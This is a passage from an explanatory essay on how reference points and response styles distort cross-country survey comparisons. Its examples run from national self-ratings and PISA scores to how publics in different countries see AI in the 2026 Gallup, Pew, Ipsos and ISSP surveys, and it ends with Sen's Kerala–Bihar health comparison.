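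Still, a gap of 0.40 between the countries is surprisingly small. It would be odd if a year abroad made almost as much difference to a Japanese student as growing up in Canada. The reference-group effect could explain this, because a shared norm cancels out when people from the same country are compared, while different norms shrink the gap between countries to 1 − *w* times its true size. If the true gap between the countries were twice the gap within Japan, the observed 0.40 would imply a *w* of about 0.44. But Japanese students who go abroad may have been more independent before they left, in which case the returnees' 13 months abroad would explain much less of the gap within Japan.

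### Was there a difference to hide?

The critics reply that the common view is wrong and the questionnaires are right. The psychologists Takano and Osaka argued that the image of the Japanese as collectivist dates from the decades up to the Second World War, when unusual circumstances pushed people to act together, and that it survived because people notice what confirms it. Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, considers the evidence against the common view irrefutable and agrees with Takano and Osaka that possible reference-group effects don't change the conclusion. He adds that Japan ranks 40th of 83 countries in the best-known index of individualism. The United States ranks first, but many countries are more collectivist than Japan.

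If the critics are right, 42 out of 76 is about what we should expect. The fourteen experts may share a stereotype with everyone else, and the words "compared to most Japanese" may remind participants of it. The experiment is also small, and exchange students and English teachers are unusual.

Heine and colleagues reply that experts are a better standard than none, and that answers moved towards the experts' opinion whenever the researchers controlled for reference groups. This reply isn't convincing for the experiment, since a stereotype shared by experts and participants would produce the same agreement. Their reply about the unusual samples is more convincing, because Westernised Japanese and Canadians with years in Japan should differ less from each other than their compatriots do, which would make the common view harder to confirm.

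Their strongest reply is the study of differences within countries, whose questionnaire mentioned no other group and so gave participants no reason to think of a stereotype. They also dispute the critics' interpretation of behavioural evidence. In experiments on conformity, Japanese participants do not conform especially often among strangers. But collectivism means loyalty to one's own group, and a study of Japanese participants within their own groups found the second-highest conformity of 133 samples.

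If people in different countries rate themselves similarly on a trait, the countries may not differ, or differing reference points may hide a difference. Little of this evidence distinguishes between these explanations, so the dispute is hard to settle without a measure of the trait that doesn't rely on self-ratings.

### Schools, clocks and conscientiousness

Schoolwork provides such a measure, because students in many countries take the same tests and also rate their own ability. Within a country, students with better results are more confident, but the countries with the best results can have less confident students. In *The reference group effect*, Van de Gaer, Grisay and colleagues (2012) analysed the 2006 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, and attributed this reversal to differences in standards and norms as well as in response styles.

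*Three Paradoxical Effects on Academic Self-Concept Across Countries, Schools, and Students* found the same in mathematics among 485,490 students in 68 countries. Students thought less of their mathematical ability if average achievement was high in their country or their school. Students at two schools in the same country usually share a language and a culture, so national response styles can't easily explain why those at the higher-achieving school are less confident.

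This is the clearest case of distortion, and it is larger than the simple model can produce. If students compared themselves with their country's true average, even *w* = 1 would only reduce the between-country relationship to zero. The relationship can turn negative only if standards rise faster than achievement, as they might where teachers and parents are never satisfied, or if response styles contribute. Both possibilities fit Van de Gaer and colleagues' explanation.

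Personality research has a similar puzzle. Within a country, conscientious people tend to earn more and live longer, but richer countries with longer life expectancy tend to have lower average ratings of conscientiousness, as Jarrett explains in *Is a taste for extreme answers distorting cross-cultural comparisons of personality?* (2012). *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared national averages with behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness. These signs correlated strongly with how conscientious each country's people were reputed to be, but not with how people rated themselves or people they knew.

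People in punctual countries may judge themselves by strict standards, but a country's reputation is not an independent measure of its citizens' character. Anyone who sees fast postal workers and accurate public clocks is likely to call the population conscientious, whether the cause is character or good management. The school results are more convincing because a mathematics test measures the ability that students are rating.

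### Social status and national wealth

The strongest evidence against the effect also uses an outside measure. Kodai Kusano and Waleed Jami's 2025 preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, examined how people rate their own social and economic status in three large international datasets. It found a strong positive correlation between countries' average ratings and their GDP per capita. If people compared themselves only with compatriots, average ratings would be unrelated to national wealth, since the average person in any country is average for that country.

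They conclude that most respondents understand a label such as "middle class" in the same absolute way everywhere, and that researchers can interpret differences between countries with greater confidence. In an earlier version of the preprint, they attributed this reading to respondents in general and encouraged researchers to take differences "at face value". In the revised version, they refer to "the majority of respondents" and no longer use the phrase "at face value".

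The correlation refutes a fully relative reading of the scale (*w* = 1), but not a partly relative one. Suppose three countries have average wealth of 2, 5 and 8 on a common scale. If *w* = 0.6 and each country's own average is the reference level, the average judgements are 0.8, 2 and 3.2. The gaps between countries shrink by 60%, but their order stays the same and the correlation with wealth is still perfect. Any value of *w* below 1 would preserve the order and the correlation if it were the same in every country, although at values close to 1 the remaining differences might be too small to distinguish from noise.

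Comparing two slopes would give an estimate of *w*. Within a country, *r* is the same for everyone, so the judgement rises by one unit for each unit of *x*. Across country averages, it rises by only 1 − *w*, because *r* rises too. If an extra 10,000 dollars raised status ratings by 1 point within countries but by 0.4 points between them, *w* would be 0.6. The calculation needs a measure of wealth that means the same within and between countries, and it assumes that status depends roughly linearly on wealth.

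Heine and colleagues wrote in their 2002 paper that real differences would disappear completely only if answers reflected nothing except a person's position relative to the cultural norm, and that people also rely on introspection. They therefore never held the fully relative version, and their disagreement with Kusano and Jami is mainly about how large *w* is.

Comparisons within countries may also explain part of the correlation. Poor countries are often more unequal than rich ones, and people with an average income may feel near the bottom if they compare themselves with a small and very wealthy elite. Wealth may also be a special case, because people in poor countries see foreign wealth on their phones every day and so have an international standard to use. Few people have a clear idea of how much foreigners value harmony, so *w* may be higher for values.

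### Income rank and well-being

A study of income suggests that the relative part can be large. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, by Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, used Gallup World Poll data from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10. The study compared the influence of absolute income with that of income rank, a person's position in the national income distribution from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

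They report that in 80% of countries, well-being is more closely associated with rank than with absolute income or relative deprivation. Relative deprivation depends on how much more other people earn, while rank depends only on how many people earn more. A person on $20,000 has the same rank whether their two neighbours earn $30,000 and $40,000 or $40,000 and $50,000, but is more deprived in the second case. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues analysed countries one by one, rank described the data best in 81 of 88 countries in 2022–2023 and in 79 of 88 a year later.

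Those country-by-country tests compare rank with deprivation. To compare rank with absolute income, the researchers pooled all countries, because the two are almost impossible to separate within one country, where their correlation averages 0.97. In the pooled data, people at the top of their national income distribution rated their lives 0.97 points higher than people at the bottom with the same absolute income. The coefficient for the logarithm of absolute income was 0.068 and not significantly different from zero. At that value, an increase in income from about $4,400 to about $26,200, the range covering the middle half of the sample, adds 0.12 points to the life rating (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.47).

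This looks like a high *w*, but the result depends on the control variables. Without the country-level controls, absolute income became significant again. One of those controls is health spending per person, which closely tracks national wealth. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues avoided controlling for GDP per capita because it would turn absolute income into another measure of relative position. Controlling for health spending may partly do the same.

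The raw averages also contradict the idea that people rate their lives only by comparison with their compatriots. Life ratings are about two points higher in the richest quarter of countries than in the poorest quarter, a larger gap than the 1.39 points, before controls, between the top and bottom of the income distribution within a country. People in rich countries may be more satisfied because of good hospitals and safe streets rather than their own incomes.

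People with a low rank may really feel worse, or they may only use the scale differently. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that a higher rank also predicted more enjoyment and laughter, and less sadness, anger, worry and stress. Differences in scale use can affect reports of particular feelings less than ratings of one's whole life, so if rank is the cause, at least part of the association is probably a judgement shift. However, the data are observational, and being happier may also lead people to earn more.

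The most troubling result for comparisons between countries is that the importance of rank varies. The difference in life rating between the bottom and the top of the income distribution was 1.69 points at the lowest level of civic engagement (volunteering and helping others) and 0.34 at the highest. If *w* varies in the same way, reference points can change the order of countries as well as shrink the gaps between them. For example, if two countries have true averages of 8 and 6 and *w* is 0.5 in both, their average judgements are 4 and 3. If *w* is 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second, the average judgements are 4 and 4.8, so the country with the lower true average has the higher average judgement.

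### Midpoints and extremes

Response styles are a separate source of distortion, though older evidence suggests that the distortion is often small. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) analyzed the answers of 5,162 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States to 57 questions on seven-point scales. Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and US students chose the extremes more often than the other three groups. These differences were small and generally did not change the comparison of averages.

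This is reassuring about midpoints and extremes but is little help with reference points. When people favour the ends of the scale, their group's average moves away from the middle, so mild approval looks like enthusiasm and mild disapproval looks like hostility. A higher standard shifts all answers in the same direction. Respondents in one country could give an unremarkable number of 1s and 7s and still judge by a stricter standard than people in neighbouring countries.

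Chen and colleagues also found that within each group, students who endorsed individualism more strongly chose extreme answers more often. Response style is therefore partly related to attitude, so an analyst who removes all differences in the use of extreme answers may also remove some real differences in opinion.

Small differences in response style can still matter when researchers relate country averages to something else. A study of 45 countries had reported that people experience love more intensely as countries develop, but less intensely beyond a certain point. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed the data in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, using a model that lets countries differ in their preference for extreme answers. The standardised coefficient for the curve halved, from −0.29 to −0.14, and they could no longer distinguish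 the curve from a flat line. They recommend trying several corrections because it isn't clear which is best.

### When to expect distortion

Vague answer options make distortion more likely. "Strongly agree" has no fixed meaning, while "at least twice a day", an example from Heine and colleagues, means the same in Osaka and Toronto. Heine and colleagues also describe a comparison of Chinese and American values in which choices in concrete scenarios matched experts' predictions but ratings on ordinary scales did not. However, a question about one concrete situation covers less than a question about a value.

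Distortion is also more likely when the question names no comparison, because respondents then choose their own. Naming a comparison helps only if it is the same for all respondents and they all know it. A question that asks people to compare themselves with others in their own country builds the reference-group effect into the survey, as the reversed result in the Canadian and Japanese experiment shows.

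Finally, the norms, as respondents perceive them, have to differ between the countries. If they don't, *r* is the same everywhere and cancels out. This is a problem for researchers, who usually compare countries on a trait because they expect the norms to differ. Comparisons within a country are safer because compatriots are more likely to share a norm, although the school results show that smaller groups can have their own norms.

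Some questions seem to be less affected even when all three conditions hold. Heine and colleagues note that ratings of self-esteem and life satisfaction differ consistently between countries, perhaps because people answer them by looking inward. But the income study suggests that life ratings are still affected, since they also depend on a person's rank.

All of these studies asked people about themselves, not about AI. The conditions probably apply to questions about AI too, but nobody has shown this by changing the comparison in such a question and asking it in several countries.

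Researchers should also decide whether the conditions hold before they see the results. *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures*, which compares Germany and Japan, treats reference-group effects as unlikely where the results matched the theory and as a possible explanation where they did not, such as the higher sense of entitlement among Japanese participants. Each judgment may be correct, but this approach can explain away any result that contradicts a theory. If researchers predicted in advance which country has the stricter norm and on which questions, the results could show that they were wrong.

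## How to read country differences in AI surveys

Most international surveys about AI have vague answer options and don't specify a comparison, so two of the conditions for distortion hold. Reference points may help explain the gaps between countries, but so may wording, samples, jobs and politics. Disagreements among the 2026 surveys help show which of these matter.

### What the surveys found

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026 (Begeek, *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026). In 34 of these countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). In 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country.

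*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories as the exceptions. Worry was also common in Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Malta and New Zealand. Frequent users of AI tend to worry less about it, yet worry is especially common in rich Western countries where many people use it every day. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

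Pew's survey also covered 37 countries. A median of 46% of people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The median was 9% for more jobs, 13% for little difference and 25% for "not sure". The Pew report, by Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, has a chapter on high-income countries, where concern is especially widespread. АПН lists the United States (71%), Greece (68%), Canada and Britain (both 61%) and France (60%) among the countries where most people expect job losses. More than half of South Koreans and Australians also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Middle-income Brazil is an exception, with 52% of Brazilians more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in the United States.

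Across countries, a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, which covered only 25 countries, the medians were 34% and 42%. The small rise in the share who were more concerned may just reflect which countries took part.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that, across 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous about it. Worldwide, almost as many people were excited as nervous, and many were both.

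In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), research institutions collaborate to ask the same questions in many countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed ISSP answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, 60% worried that AI would take over many human jobs, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. Worry about jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the United States at 68%.

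| Survey | Interviews | What people rated | Answers offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | April to July 2026 | Whether AI makes them feel happy, sad, worried and so on | Yes or no for each feeling |
| Pew, feelings | February to June 2026 | The increased use of AI in daily life | More excited, more concerned, or equally both |
| Pew, jobs | February to June 2026 | The effect of AI on jobs in their country over 20 years | More jobs, fewer jobs, not much difference, not sure |
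| Ipsos | March and April 2025, for the previous edition | Statements that AI products and services make them excited, or nervous | Agree or disagree with each |
| ISSP, jobs | Late 2022 to early 2026 | The prospect that machines, computer programmes and AI take over many jobs in 10 years | Five points, from very worried to not at all worried |
| ISSP, uses | Late 2022 to early 2026 | Riding in a driverless car; surgery by a robot | 0 to 10 for comfort |

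### How much depends on the question

"Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, while Gallup found the opposite mood in the same number of countries. The countries differ, since Pew surveyed India, Australia and Malaysia, which Gallup's release did not yet include. Gallup also asked about feelings rather than jobs.

Gallup and Pew can get opposite results from the same people even when both ask about feelings. Suppose that out of 100 people, 50 are both curious and worried about AI, 25 are only curious, 15 are only worried, and 10 are neither. Separate yes-or-no questions would find 75 curious people and 65 worried ones, so positive feelings would be more common. Pew instead asks people to weigh positive and negative feelings against each other. If 30 of the 50 people with mixed feelings answer "equally" and 20 answer "more concerned", then 35 people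 in total are more concerned and at most 25 are more excited. As in this example, curiosity was the most common feeling in Gallup's survey, by a wide margin, according to Begeek, which lists it as a positive feeling, although someone can be curious about AI because it frightens them.

Gallup chose separate questions after testing a draft question in 48 interviews in late 2025. The draft asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Lau and Nugroho report that it drew more thoughtful responses than other general questions, but participants objected to having to choose between the two. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people.

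Because of the interviews, Gallup also changed how it explains AI. Defining AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused people more than it helped. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools that Gallup selects for each country. This makes respondents more likely to think of a real product, but the product may differ between countries. The ISSP's questions about cars and surgery have the opposite strength and weakness. For example, a driverless car is much the same in Warsaw and Manila, but few respondents have ever been in one.

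Gallup asks its attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI, a median of 81% according to Gault. In countries where many people have not heard of AI, the results describe the better-informed part of the population. In the test interviews, people who had heard of AI but never used it often gave reasoned answers. Lau and Nugroho still want data from the full survey before concluding that such answers are reliable.

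A country's ranking can depend heavily on the question. South Korea had the lowest share of people more concerned than excited about AI among the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, as Axios reported, but in 2026 it tied for first among 37 countries in expecting job losses. Italy was the only country to match the American level of concern in Pew's 2025 survey. Yet when YouGov asked people in nine Western countries that August whether the negatives of AI would outweigh the positives, at most 27% of Italians said they would, compared with at least 31% of Americans.

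People also give very different answers about themselves and about society. In YouGov's survey, between 45% and 66% of people in each country expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers worried about their own current job. The gap between these two questions is larger than the gap between any two of the nine countries on either question. Comparing one country's answers about society with another's answers about personal prospects would therefore show a large national difference even if none existed.

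Errors in secondary reports can also make surveys seem to disagree. Stanford HAI states that in 2025 more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. This is hard to reconcile with the 76% who told Pew a year later that they expected fewer jobs. The accompanying Stanford HAI chart shows answers to a different question, about whether to prioritise scientific progress or regulation, so the 60% figure may be a mistake.

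### The Philippines and its neighbours

Polls often find South-East Asia optimistic about AI. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI summarises, people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous, and over 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. In the ISSP data, however, the Philippines was the most negative of the 29 countries on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

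Ipsos's 2025 survey covered South-East Asian countries other than the Philippines, which is the only country from the region in the ISSP data. So the two surveys' results conflict only if Filipinos resemble their neighbours, which neither survey can show. Pew's 2026 survey is more useful here because it covered all five countries. "Not sure" was the most common answer to its question about jobs in both the Philippines and Thailand, which suggests one resemblance.

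That result also shows the effect of wording. If "not sure" was the most common answer, fewer than half of Filipinos could have told Pew they expected fewer jobs, yet 82% told the ISSP they were worried. Someone can worry about losing a job without predicting that it will happen. The ISSP's question is also broader, since it mentions machines and computer programmes as well as AI.

How optimistic people elsewhere in the region appear also depends on how the question is worded. People can expect AI to change their lives profoundly and still dread the change. Indonesians were among the most excited respondents in Ipsos's survey. But in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, they were the most likely to describe their feelings about AI's growing role as "cautious" (34%).

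Online samples may also distort country comparisons. Ipsos recruits most of its respondents online, and people who join online panels in middle-income countries tend to be younger, more urban and more educated than the rest of the population. Suppose that 40% of a country's people resemble online panel members and that 80% of this group are excited about AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The national figure would be 62%, but an online survey would report 80%. Something like this seems to have happened in a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. More than 80% of the surveyed employees in India and Nigeria said they used AI regularly at work, a higher share than in most rich countries. But Stanford HAI points out that, in data on whole populations, people use AI more in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that country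 differences remained after they controlled for age and education. These controls help, but a 50-year-old farmer who belongs to an online panel may not think like other farmers of that age.

An online survey in some middle-income countries might exaggerate both excitement about AI and fear for jobs. TechSpot reports that in many of the middle-income countries in Pew's survey, richer and more educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because others were more often unsure. Sampling cannot explain the optimism in Singapore, where nearly everyone is online and Gallup found that 89% of people had positive feelings.

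The definition of an educated person can also vary. In its 25-country report, Pew Research Center (2025) counted people who had finished upper secondary school as more educated in middle-income countries and as less educated in high-income ones. This is reasonable for comparisons within a country, but it means "educated Indians" and "educated Germans" have different amounts of schooling.

Survey mode (whether people answer to an interviewer or on a screen) varies among the ISSP countries. People tend to give more positive answers to an interviewer than on a web form, so interviews in the Philippines would be more likely to understate worry than to overstate it. Differences in mode and sample can make results hard to compare even within one country. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans some of its questions in a separate survey and left the United States out of parts of the analysis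 because it could not directly compare the two samples.

The ISSP interviews also took place over more than three years. Ipsos found that attitudes changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. In the United States, however, the share of people who expect fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among Americans under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Changes of this size could reorder countries in the middle of the ISSP ranking, but they are too small to produce the 39-point gap between Finland and the Philippines.

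Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the choice of countries and questions. However, respondents in the Philippines were still more worried than those in 28 other countries who answered the same three questions. Wording cannot explain this difference unless the translations differed in meaning.

### Why 5 to 7 percent is not a small difference

Bautista and colleagues estimate that 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes lies between countries and the rest between people in the same country. National averages can still differ widely, because for yes-or-no outcomes even large gaps between countries produce a small percentage.

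If 50% of people are worried in one country and 70% in another of equal size, 60% are worried overall. If a worried person counts as 1 and anyone else as 0, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01, or about 4% of the total. A gap of 20 percentage points therefore accounts for less of the variation than the differences between the ISSP countries do.

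Bautista and colleagues used a multilevel logistic regression, which gives every country its own log-odds of worry. If σ² is the variance of these log-odds between countries, the usual formula for the share of variation between countries is:

σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

The term π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance the model assigns to individuals. A share of 5% implies a σ of 0.42, and a share of 7% implies 0.50. If the average is 60%, we would expect 95% of countries to have between 40% and 77% of people worried with a 5% share, and between 36% and 80% with a 7% share. The actual range of 43% to 82% is about what the formula predicts.

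The low percentage means that nationality is a poor guide to what an individual thinks. A randomly chosen Filipino and a randomly chosen Finn would give the same answer, worried or not worried, about 46% of the time. But a country's average can be precise even when individuals vary a lot. With about 1,400 respondents per country, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 points, or somewhat more after accounting for survey weights. The difference between Finland and the Philippines is far larger than that, but many countries in the middle are too close together to rank, as Bautista and colleagues warn.

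The 93% or more of the variation that lies within countries includes careless answers and passing moods as well as settled opinion. If half of it were such noise, removing that noise would raise the share between countries from 6% to about 11% of the remaining variation.

The result also does not set an upper limit on how strongly reference points affect answers. Reference points vary within countries too, since two people in Manila can have very different experiences of doctors. Between countries, the stewardship and substitution pathways can offset each other, so country averages may hardly differ even if both pathways are strong.

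### Rival explanations

The table lists seven explanations for differences between national averages. Most also predict something about people within a country, and those predictions are often easier to test.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern between countries | Predicted pattern within a country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different reference points | Less favourable views where the human service that AI would replace is better | Less favourable views among people with access to a good human service |
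| Income and exposure of jobs | More fear of job losses in rich countries with many office jobs, but no more fear of other uses | More fear of job losses in exposed occupations |
| Frequency of use | Less worry where more people use AI | Less worry among frequent users |
| Democracy | Lower acceptance in more democratic countries with the same income | None, since everyone lives under the same regime |
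| General mood | More worry where life is stressful or dangerous | More worry among people who are anxious about other things |
| Response style | The same habit in answers to unrelated questions | The same habit in some groups, on every topic |
| Real differences in how AI is used | Views that follow what AI does locally | Different views among people who encounter different uses |

The published data can partly rule out response style as an explanation, because the surveys contain both positive and negative questions. People who tend to agree with any statement would call themselves both excited and nervous. Ipsos found that Europeans and North Americans were generally less excited and more nervous than others, which a habit of agreeing cannot produce. Filipinos in the ISSP data chose the upper end of the scale for worry and the lower end for comfort, so a preference for high numbers does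 not explain their answers. A preference for extreme answers is harder to rule out because it could inflate the number of very uncomfortable people, though it should also inflate the number of very comfortable ones. Older studies found that such habits have small effects on averages, so they are unlikely to explain gaps of 30 or 40 points.

The job-exposure explanation fits South Korea well, since South Koreans are among the most likely to expect job losses but are comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. It does not fit the Philippines, where people were the most negative about all three. The News International reported a related explanation from Moira Fagan of Pew, who suggests that people in rich countries have heard more about AI and that those who have heard more are more likely to expect job losses. This explanation also works better for individuals than for countries.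 According to АПН, 48% of people in the United States and more than half in France have heard or read a lot about AI, yet Americans were 11 points more likely than the French to expect job losses.

Frequency of use cannot be the main reason for American worry. According to Begeek, 74% of Americans in Gallup's survey felt worried, as did 68% of those who used AI daily. Among Canadians who had heard of AI, 64% were worried, so Americans would still worry more than Canadians even if they all used AI daily and felt like today's daily users. Singapore had the highest share of daily users (46%) and very positive feelings, which is consistent with frequent use reducing worry, but it differs from the United States in many other ways. Even for individuals, the direction of the effect is unclear. Diego-Rosell told Gault that experience may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already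 trust it may be more willing to use it. "Daily" use is also a crude category, because in Gallup's test interviews people who used AI once a day felt very differently about it from people who used it many times a day.

The most detailed statistical evidence concerns democracy. In a working paper from a Hungarian research institute, Kiss and Rosa-García analysed country averages from the same 47-country Melbourne and KPMG survey. They found that each additional point on a 0-to-10 democracy index was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI on a 1-to-7 scale. They then controlled for age, gender, education, GDP per capita and three measures of how well people know AI.

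| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change per point of democracy, no controls | With all controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) |

The controls remove between three fifths and three quarters of the association. The remaining association is small. A five-point difference in democracy, roughly that between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, corresponds to a 0.23-point difference in acceptance. The result held when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But the full model has 11 predictors for 47 countries, and they caution against adding more because of the risk of overfitting. Some of the controls may also be consequences of acceptance. If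 people learn about AI because they approve of it, controlling for knowledge removes part of the effect.

Kiss and Rosa-García also tested whether democracy explains why people in emerging economies are more enthusiastic about AI than people in advanced ones. Adding the democracy index reduced the gap by 35 to 40%. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions demand fewer explanations, which would make them more accepting of AI systems that give none. In the model's terms, this is a reference-point effect, because a government that never explains itself sets a low standard for AI. Democracy and reference points therefore partly overlap as explanations, but the correlation could also reflect something else about undemocratic countries, such as deference to authority.

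The nine countries YouGov surveyed are all rich democracies, but their attitudes to AI differ considerably. Only 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. Neither wealth nor democracy explains why Danes are more hopeful than Britons. A common language might explain it, since people in English-speaking countries read many of the same warnings about AI, but YouGov did not test this.

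Diego-Rosell suggested general mood as an explanation for the results in Egypt and the Palestinian territories. He told Gault that where stress and worry are already high, they may affect reactions to AI, although Gallup's data cannot show how much. For Palestinians, real differences in how AI is used are just as plausible an explanation, since Gault notes that Israel has used AI to pick bombing targets in Gaza. Gallup could investigate further with its own World Poll, which also asks people about worry and stress in general. If Palestinians were no more negative about AI than equally stressed people elsewhere, mood would be enough to explain their answers.

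A study of a related attitude, willingness to accept AI in human roles, suggests that differences in personal mood are not enough to explain why countries vary so much. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in the summer of 2023. Respondents said whether they would accept an AI companion, an AI doctor, an AI teacher for their child, or a chatbot to discuss a minor mental health problem. After the researchers adjusted for optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety, loneliness, gender and trust in online information, national levels of willingness still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for every role, while optimism and life satisfaction contributed less. The data come from before most people had used chatbots, and a questionnaire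 about anxiety in the past two weeks may miss what it is like to live in a war.

Real differences between countries in how AI is used should matter less when everyone judges the same application. The ISSP's questions about driverless cars and robotic surgery come close to this, and the share of variation that lies between countries is about as large for these questions as for jobs. But respondents may imagine the car on their own roads and the robot in their own hospital, and so judge slightly different things.

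Robotic surgery also comes closest to testing reference points in these surveys, because the obvious alternative is a human surgeon. If people judged the robot mainly against the care they know, it should appeal more to Filipinos, many of whom have poor access to surgery, than to people in Japan and South Korea, whose hospitals are excellent. In the ISSP data, it appeals more to people in Japan and South Korea. Singapore is a similar problem for the theory, since its people have some of the best public services in the world and are among the most positive about AI.

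Reference points also do not easily explain rapid changes in attitudes. Nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The quality of courts, hospitals and benefit offices rarely changes much in a year, so the rise probably did not come from a change in the services with which Indians compare AI.

None of this refutes the reference-point explanation, because the trust in AI that good institutions create (*b* in the model) can outweigh the higher standard they set (*w*). *b* may be larger than *w* in Singapore and Japan, and smaller in Britain. But if both can vary by country, the model fits any ranking, so country averages alone cannot test it. A test would require respondents to rate both the human service and the AI that might replace it, and none of these surveys asked them to do so.

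## Deciding whether a reference point is an error or part of the value

Suppose a survey asked people to rate both their benefit office and the AI that might replace it, and the results showed that people with good offices think less of AI because their offices are good. The analyst would then know that reference points explain part of the gap between countries, but would still have to decide whether to remove their effect, depending on what the data are for.

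A reporting shift is easy to classify as an error. When two people hold the same opinion but choose different answers, a comparison of attitudes should treat them as equal, and correcting their scores doesn't change what either of them thinks. The correction can change the conclusion. In *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, women rated their health better than men did, but the difference reversed once the researchers adjusted for how respondents used the answer options.

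A judgement shift is harder to deal with, because people mean what they say. In the chatbot example, everyone perceives a quality of 6, but people in country A judge the chatbot at 4.5 and people in country B, who have a better office, judge it at 2. An analyst who removes the reference point gets 6 in both countries, which is a fair summary of how good people think the chatbot is but hides the dissatisfaction in B. The analyst could instead close the gap by converting all answers to one country's standard. With A's standard, both publics score 4.5 and look fairly content. With B's, both score 2 and look unimpressed. The data can't show which standard is right, so the result depends partly on the analyst's own opinion of what is good enough.

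Medical researchers have a similar problem, because illness and recovery change the standards by which patients judge their health. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, found that patients compared themselves with their own earlier health, with sicker people and with what they had expected. In *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making*, Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues (2021) argue that whether to adjust for such changes depends on the decision being made. A doctor who wants to know how a patient sees their health today can use the answer unadjusted, but a changed standard can mislead a hospital that wants to know whether the patient has improved since last year.

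### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

The best-known argument against relying on people's own standards also comes from research on health. In *Health: perception versus observation*, Amartya Sen (2002) compared Indian states. Kerala has the highest life expectancy in India, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people can read. Yet it also has by far the highest rate of reported illness, even when people of the same age are compared. Bihar has poor schools and clinics and a lower life expectancy, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans report even higher rates of each disease than Keralites do. If self-reports measured health accurately, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

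Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising their illnesses, while people without these may take a treatable condition for a natural state. In the model, this could happen in two ways. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure is wrong about *x*, while someone who has been tired since childhood, like everyone else in the village, notices the tiredness but judges it by a low *r*.

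Some of Kerala's extra illness may be real, since people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. However, the illness rates in Sen's chart count acute conditions, which longer life does not explain well. A weakness of Sen's comparison is that it pairs life expectancies from the mid-1990s with Indian illness reports from the mid-1970s.

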